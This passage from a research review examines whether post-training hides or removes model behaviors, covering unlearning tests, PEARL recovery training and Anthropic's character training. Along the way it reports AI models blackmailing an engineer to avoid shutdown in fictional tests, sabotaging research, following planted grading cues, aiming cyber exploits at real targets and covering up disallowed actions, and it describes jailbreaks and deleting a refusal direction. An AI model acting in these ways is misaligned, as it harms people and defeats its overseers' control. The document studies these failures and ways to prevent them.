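| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The model with the lower learning rate reached 44% in 30 steps and the control took 300, so the savings ratio is about 10, as it is at 81%. The other suppressed model had the fastest start of the three but hadn't reached 81% after 3,000 steps, so its ratio at that level is below 1. The result therefore depends on the level the experimenter chooses. The samples were probably small, since almost every percentage Jain and colleagues report for this test corresponds to a whole number of stories out of 16.

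These models were very small, and their fine-tuning was much narrower than an assistant's post-training. Still, Jain and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can hide an ability without deleting it, both by intervening on the ability directly and by measuring how fast it returned.

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) used a similar approach to evaluate the tests themselves. Kaleem trained GPT-2 Small and Qwen3 0.6B on the birth cities of invented people, then made the models forget 48 of these facts. Kaleem trained one comparison model without those 48 facts. In another, Kaleem froze the lower layers during unlearning, so the facts had to remain encoded there even if the model no longer stated them.

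In an unusually strict relearning test, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half, so the new data never contained the answers being tested. Relearning distinguished the models with frozen layers from the one that had never known the facts, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. Probes did better, at 0.81 to 0.91. The models' ordinary answers barely distinguished them, at 0.52 to 0.55.

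Kaleem then applied the tests to two standard unlearning methods, with no frozen layers. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains a model to avoid the answers it is meant to forget, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations on that material toward a random direction. In Qwen3, the probes found almost nothing left after either method. But both models relearned the facts faster than the model that had never known them, and the RMU model also relearned faster than the model that had never been made to forget. Kaleem suggests that the weights may still be close to the earlier solution when a linear probe can no longer read the answer from the activations. Post-training also makes only small changes to most weights, so the same explanation could apply to base-model behavior.

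Unlearned models also differed from the never-taught model even without retraining. The never-taught GPT-2 gave the correct birthplace an average log-probability of −9, while the unlearned versions gave it between −28 and −46. Part of that drop was general damage, because the birthplaces of people the model had never been taught about also became less likely. The rest was specific to the forgotten facts, and a model with no information about a person would not be expected to make that person's true birthplace especially unlikely.

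Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found that methods that push down the unwanted answers, including NPO, ended much farther from a retrained model than methods that try to restore the earlier distribution. On a standard benchmark, the KL divergence was 0.7 to 1.2 for the first group and about 0.1 for the second. So if a behavior is much rarer than in a model that never learned it, it may be suppressed rather than absent.

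### Medical knowledge and the savings ratio

The largest of these controlled comparisons is about knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to keep them from learning medicine. For their main control, they ranked the pages by medical content and filtered out the most medical ones, which made up 20% of the text. In another version, they removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole pages.

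Glarou and Jaggi's own method, suppression during pretraining, started from the same filtered pages. At regular intervals (every 50 steps in most runs), they also trained the model for one step of *gradient ascent* on some of the removed pages, which made it worse at predicting them. As an example of unlearning after pretraining, they applied RMU to the finished filtered model, using as much medical text as suppression had used.

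They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted new PubMed text as well as a model pretrained on all the pages. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached this level fastest. The table gives the results for the largest size. The savings ratios use the filtered model as the control and are calculated from the unrounded ratios of training tokens that Glarou and Jaggi report.

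| Model with 1.03 billion parameters | PubMed tokens needed | Relative to filtering | Savings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered pages (control) | 0.10 million | 1 | 1 |
| Filtered pages, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| Filtered words and phrases | 0.23 million | 2.16 | 0.46 |
| Filtered pages, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.36 | 0.05 |

For suppression during pretraining, the savings ratio is 1/20.36, or about 0.05. The gap between suppression and filtering grew with model size. At 113 million parameters, suppression needed only about three times as much retraining as filtering, a ratio of 0.33. RMU needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as filtering at every size.

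A behavior's fast return under further training doesn't prove that the model had stored it. The filtered model, which was pretrained without the most medical pages, caught up on medicine after about 100,000 tokens of further training, or roughly 0.0005% of its pretraining. Its pretraining data still included a great deal of biology and other science, along with whatever medical text the filter missed, and that was enough for it to learn the rest quickly.

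It is also a mistake to treat slow return as proof of absence. The suppressed model took 20 times as long to learn as the filtered model did. Ignorance of the removed pages can't explain the difference, because the filtered model had not trained on them at all. Suppression must have made the model harder to teach, so a savings ratio below 1 can reflect resistance to learning. Glarou and Jaggi don't know whether the model resisted because less medical knowledge remained or because it organized its knowledge differently.

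The size of the initial increase in loss is also a poor guide to how much retraining is needed to restore the behavior. In a comparison of two ways to run suppression on a 113-million-parameter model, the first raised loss on PubMed by 0.47 and the second by 10.99. But both models needed almost the same amount of retraining, 1.66 and 1.62 times as much as filtering, because most of the larger increase disappeared within the first few steps.

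Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already missed most medical pages, so these figures don't measure how well RMU erases medical knowledge. Their target was also the ability to predict PubMed text, which includes the style of research papers as well as their content. On medical exam questions, the two largest suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones after a much longer fine-tuning run. A model can regain the old loss on a type of text without regaining everything it might have learned from that text.

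Whether an unlearned model recovers old behavior faster than a model retrained without it can depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned a class of images with generators retrained without that class. After brief relearning, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model when the data were handwritten digits, but more of it when the data were photographs of celebrities.

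### A control for base-like text

None of these controlled experiments covers a base model's ordinary habits, such as continuing a document. Those habits are hard to test because every language model with normal pretraining has learned them. The models that Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned from random weights come closest to a control that never had them, but they also lack most of the vocabulary and general knowledge that pretraining provides. A post-trained model would therefore learn to write web pages much faster than those models, even if post-training had removed its old habits.

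Kaleem's strategy of testing on material absent from the retraining data would work better. A researcher could briefly train a post-trained model on plain text about one subject, such as law, and then compare its probabilities for forum threads, recipes and computer code with those of its original base model. The retraining would probably improve its predictions on any plain text, so the researcher should also compare it with an equally capable base model from another family. If it moved much closer to its own base model than to the other one on this other material, the legal text could not easily explain the difference.

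## Training models to recover from reversion

A post-trained model that starts an unwanted answer often continues it, because ordinary post-training gives it little practice at recovering. In most training examples, the answer is good from the first word. Recovery training starts the model partway into an unwanted answer and trains it to recover.

The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert. A good driver stays in the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of returning to it. A learner that drifts a little reaches situations it has never seen, makes worse mistakes there and drifts further. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the situations it reached, and adding those answers to the training data.

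A single reversion can spoil much of an answer if the model doesn't recover. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of reverting to base-model behavior at each token of a 500-token answer. If it never recovers, an average of about 107 tokens per answer will be bad. If it always recovers within ten tokens, the average is at most five, even though the chance of reverting is the same.

In 2024, Qi and colleagues applied this idea to language models. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so an attacker who supplies those tokens can get around it. Their *recovery examples* begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which the model learns to imitate. By the reweighting formula, if all continuations of a bad opening earn the same reward, an optimal model continues it just as its base model would. Recovery training instead favors the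 continuations that switch to a refusal.

### How PEARL works

He and colleagues replace imitation with reinforcement learning in a method called *Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (PEARL). It extends GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once a model behaves well on most prompts, it rarely starts a bad answer during training, so GRPO has few chances to teach it to recover from one.

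In PEARL, the developer first samples 50 answers to each training prompt from the misbehaving model and keeps those that show the unwanted behavior. An optional second stage briefly fine-tunes the model on good answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes several continuations from each of three starting points per prompt. One is the prompt alone, and the other two add the opening of a saved bad answer, cut off at a random point.

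The reward depends only on the continuation, and training adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote itself. The model therefore isn't penalized for an opening it didn't choose, and it doesn't learn to reproduce that opening. PEARL then compares each continuation with the others from the same starting point. If a continuation has reward r, and its group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its *advantage* is

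A = (r − μ) / σ,

limited to values between −2 and 2. A positive advantage makes the continuation more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

The separate groups matter because recovery is harder than answering well from the start. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, and all four continuations of a clean prompt score 0.8. After a bad opening, three continuations score −0.6, and one that partly recovers scores 0.2. The mean of all eight is 0.2, so the recovery would have an advantage of zero if they were compared together. The mean of its own group is −0.4, which gives the recovery an advantage of 1.73. The clean continuations all have the same score, so PEARL discards that group.

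PEARL's objective can include a KL penalty, but He and colleagues set it to zero in their first test, so the reweighting formula doesn't apply to that test.

### A model that follows planted hints

He and colleagues first trained models to misbehave in response to a narrow trigger. They used 2,000 multiple-choice questions and gave 80% of them a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a line of fake grading code, that pointed to a wrong option. In the training answers, the reasoning mentioned the cue partway through and ended with the wrong option.

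The *exploit rate* measures how often a model switches to the planted answer when a cue is present, counting only questions it answers correctly without the cue. Training raised the exploit rate of GPT-OSS-20B from 26.1% to 70.3%.

The researchers then tried to suppress the cheating with 1,000 other cued questions, paired with honest reasoning and correct answers. One method, adapted from Qi and colleagues, was a supervised version of recovery training. It used the same kind of bad openings as PEARL but followed each with a fixed sentence, starting "On reflection, I should not continue down that path", and a good answer to imitate. To test whether the suppression lasted, they fine-tuned each suppressed model on the original cheating data. The table shows GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate.

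| Suppression method | Before retraining | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on good answers | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Supervised recovery | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

After 2,000 examples, only the PEARL model still followed hints less often than the original GPT-OSS-20B. The effect of supervised recovery lasted no longer than that of ordinary SFT, so exposure to bad openings was not enough by itself. PEARL's effect may have lasted longer because it trains on the model's own attempts to recover rather than on a fixed script. But PEARL also generated up to three times as many answers as GRPO in this test, and some of its advantage could come from the extra answers.

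Harmless training on 6,000 unrelated math and coding examples also brought back some of the cheating. The exploit rate rose from 2.0% to 4.1% with PEARL and from 5.9% to 11.1% with SFT. Both rates roughly doubled, so PEARL's advantage here came mostly from its lower starting point.

PEARL did not last longer than SFT in every model. In Qwen3 4B, PEARL started with a lower exploit rate than SFT (1.6% against 3.9%), and both reached about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples. After 2,000, the SFT model cheated much less than the PEARL model. He and colleagues suggest that SFT did well because its data directly targeted the cue. But SFT lasted less well on GPT-OSS-20B with the same kind of data, so the difference must also depend on the model.

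Harmless training is a poor test of whether suppression lasts in Qwen3 4B, because it lowered the exploit rate even where the earlier suppression had failed. Plain GRPO left the model with an exploit rate of 74.8%. After training on the 6,000 math and coding examples, that rate was only 5.2%, close to the 4.0% for PEARL and 4.5% for SFT.

### A model that misbehaves broadly

The second test had no trigger. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which caused emergent misalignment. Such a model may respond to a message like "Hey, I feel bored" by suggesting that the user take expired medication. The researchers asked eight open-ended questions 100 times each and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30, and 29.5% of the answers did.

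Because there was no cue to target, the researchers used 500 general safety questions with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. They then retrained each model on the 6,000 examples of insecure code for up to three passes. The table also includes the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never trained on that code.

| Model | Misaligned answers before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 |
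|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-OSS-20B | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Supervised recovery | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after brief SFT | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

PEARL's improvement also carried over to 48 questions that weren't used in training. After 18,000 examples, the PEARL model gave misaligned answers to these questions 2.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the SFT model. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and also supplied the training reward, so the model could have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini in particular would rate well. But three other models rated at most 0.5% of the answers misaligned after the full retraining.

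Much of the durability seems to come from reinforcement learning itself. He and colleagues compared GRPO and PEARL without the brief SFT stage, using the same number of sampled answers per prompt for both. After training on 18,000 insecure-code examples, the GRPO model gave misaligned answers 1.5% of the time (about 12 of 800) and the PEARL model 0.12% (about 1 of 800). The bad openings therefore helped, but GRPO without them was already far more durable than SFT.

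### What recovery can show about suppression

PEARL's success doesn't establish whether it suppressed or removed the bad behavior. Training may have suppressed it with a better gate, one that keeps checking an answer after the first few tokens and steers the model back whenever the text goes wrong. Or it may have changed the distribution itself, so that a bad opening no longer makes more bad text likely. Either change would help the model recover from the openings used in training, and could also help it recover on new questions.

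If PEARL had only removed the effects of the first round of insecure code, the retrained model should have become misaligned about as easily as the original GPT-OSS-20B did. Instead, its misalignment reached 1.7%, compared with 26.5% for the original. PEARL must have added some resistance to retraining, as Glarou and Jaggi's suppression did for medicine. He and colleagues did not apply PEARL to the original model, so it isn't clear how much of this resistance depends on having first trained the model to misbehave.

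One small check suggests that PEARL changed the model's written reasoning as well as its final answers. On 30 cued questions, He and colleagues looked for correct final answers that followed reasoning toward the planted answer. These made up 33% of the cheating model's correct answers, at most 7% after any suppression method, and almost none after PEARL. The check covers only what the model writes, so the old mechanism could still be present in its activations. Better tests would use openings longer than those in training, or edits that disable the recovery mechanism.

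A larger limitation is that He and colleagues installed both behaviors by fine-tuning small LoRA adapters on a few thousand examples. A habit learned in pretraining comes from far more training and may be connected to many useful skills. The hint test comes slightly closer to this case, because the original GPT-OSS-20B already followed 26.1% of hints and PEARL brought the rate well below that. But the original model had already been post-trained, so the habit may not have come from pretraining.

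A direct test would start an assistant's response partway through text such as notebook metadata and reward the assistant for returning to the user's request. The reward would have to distinguish lapses from cases where the user wants a file continued, or training could damage the assistant's useful ability to continue files. PEARL also needs a supply of bad answers and a reliable way to recognize them. He et al. note that PEARL can cover only the kinds of failure that the sampled model produces.

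### Changing what the model falls back on

Another strategy is to change the character the model falls back on, so that a lapse does less harm. Anthropic tried this after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, the behavior might have spread from training on other skills, or safety training might have left gaps in which the model reverted to what it learned in pretraining.

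They think the third explanation is largely responsible. Safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of chat, while the tests had the model act on its own using software tools. In their view, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters often do in fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved often when the AI in the story was named Claude, and considerably more often when it had another name.

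This supports the idea that the model had moved away from the assistant's character, but it doesn't show that the base model would have done the same. Kutasov and colleagues also argue that further reinforcement learning made the behavior less common, so their safety training and its rewards are unlikely to have caused it. That is stronger evidence against the first explanation than the second, because the follow-up runs used environments aimed at harmlessness, not the full range of skills Claude 4 had trained on.

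The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples. In the first kind, which closely resembled the tests, an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical but declined. The second kind used similar situations, but the AI explained its ethical reasoning. In the third kind, a *user* faced the dilemma, and the AI gave advice. The table shows the average rate of misbehavior on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

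| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI declines to act unethically | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| AI declines and explains its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| AI advises a user on a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, even though they were much less like the tests. They also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit of misbehavior. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. As the last step in making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

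A low score on a test that resembles a model's training is weak evidence that a behavior is gone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas.

In a further experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, before giving it ordinary chat training. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. This is good evidence that expectations learned from documents influence what the assistant does, as the persona selection model predicts. Changing those expectations can make reversion less harmful.

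The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning in a smaller, Haiku-class model. However, that training also rewarded harmless behavior, so it was an easier test of durability than PEARL's, which used the data that had caused the misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models, even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, because they had learned about the character without fully adopting it.

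Seven months later, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is an assessment from within Anthropic, not a controlled result, but it fits the contrast between the kinds of training data. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. The advice examples show that some character training can generalize to situations very different from those in training, but not that it usually does.

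### Installing the character during pretraining

Minder and colleagues start even earlier, with a method called synthetic persona pretraining. They wrote a constitution for their assistant and had another language model comment on about 10% of the documents in the pretraining data. The comments average about 53 tokens, are written in the first person, and judge the preceding text by the constitution. A special token marks the start of each comment, and the same token later marks the assistant's turns in conversation. The model still trains on the original documents, so it also learns many other voices.

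The main experiment compared models with 3 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and others only near the end. Both groups trained on the same text in total, so the comparison isolates the effect of timing. Every model then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations written in the assistant's character.

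On moral dilemmas unlike those in training, the models with early comments preferred the harmful option about 19 percentage points less often than models with late comments and 18 points less often than ordinary models. In a smaller experiment, using models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the gaps were only about 4 and 2 points. Timing mattered less for resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and late comments worked at least as well as early ones.

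Post-training still had to connect the assistant to the character from pretraining. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary answers to the same prompts, most of the advantage on moral dilemmas disappeared. In another test, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The models with early comments still cited the missing article at 21% of their usual rate, and ordinary models never did. The assistant was therefore using something it could only have learned in pretraining. This supports the persona selection model's central claim, at least for a character that developers planted.

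Refusals were much easier to undo than values. Minder and colleagues changed the chat template in one test and deleted the models' internal refusal direction in another. Both changes broke the refusals in every model, and the models trained on comments lost the most resistance to jailbreaks. But the models with early comments still followed the constitution best and chose harmful options least often. In these models, a small change can disable refusal, but the preferences learned in pretraining depend less on refusal.

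Further training produced a similar split. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Early comments gave no clear protection against this. The models' values also weakened, although the models with early comments kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the success rate back to about 2% and largely restored the values.

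Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training cannot install values that the model did not learn in pretraining. That is too strong a claim to base on models of this size that had only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also measured values by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, because the models often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. A model could favor the right answer on such a test and still act differently when using tools.

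The Claude experiments also make it less plausible that values must be instilled by a strict deadline in training. Late comments barely improved the small models' choices in moral dilemmas, but documents added after pretraining sharply reduced blackmail in a Claude model. The difference could come from model size, the use of whole stories instead of short comments, or the tests used. Kutasov and colleagues did not test a Claude model trained on the documents from the start, so their results can't show whether earlier training would have worked better.
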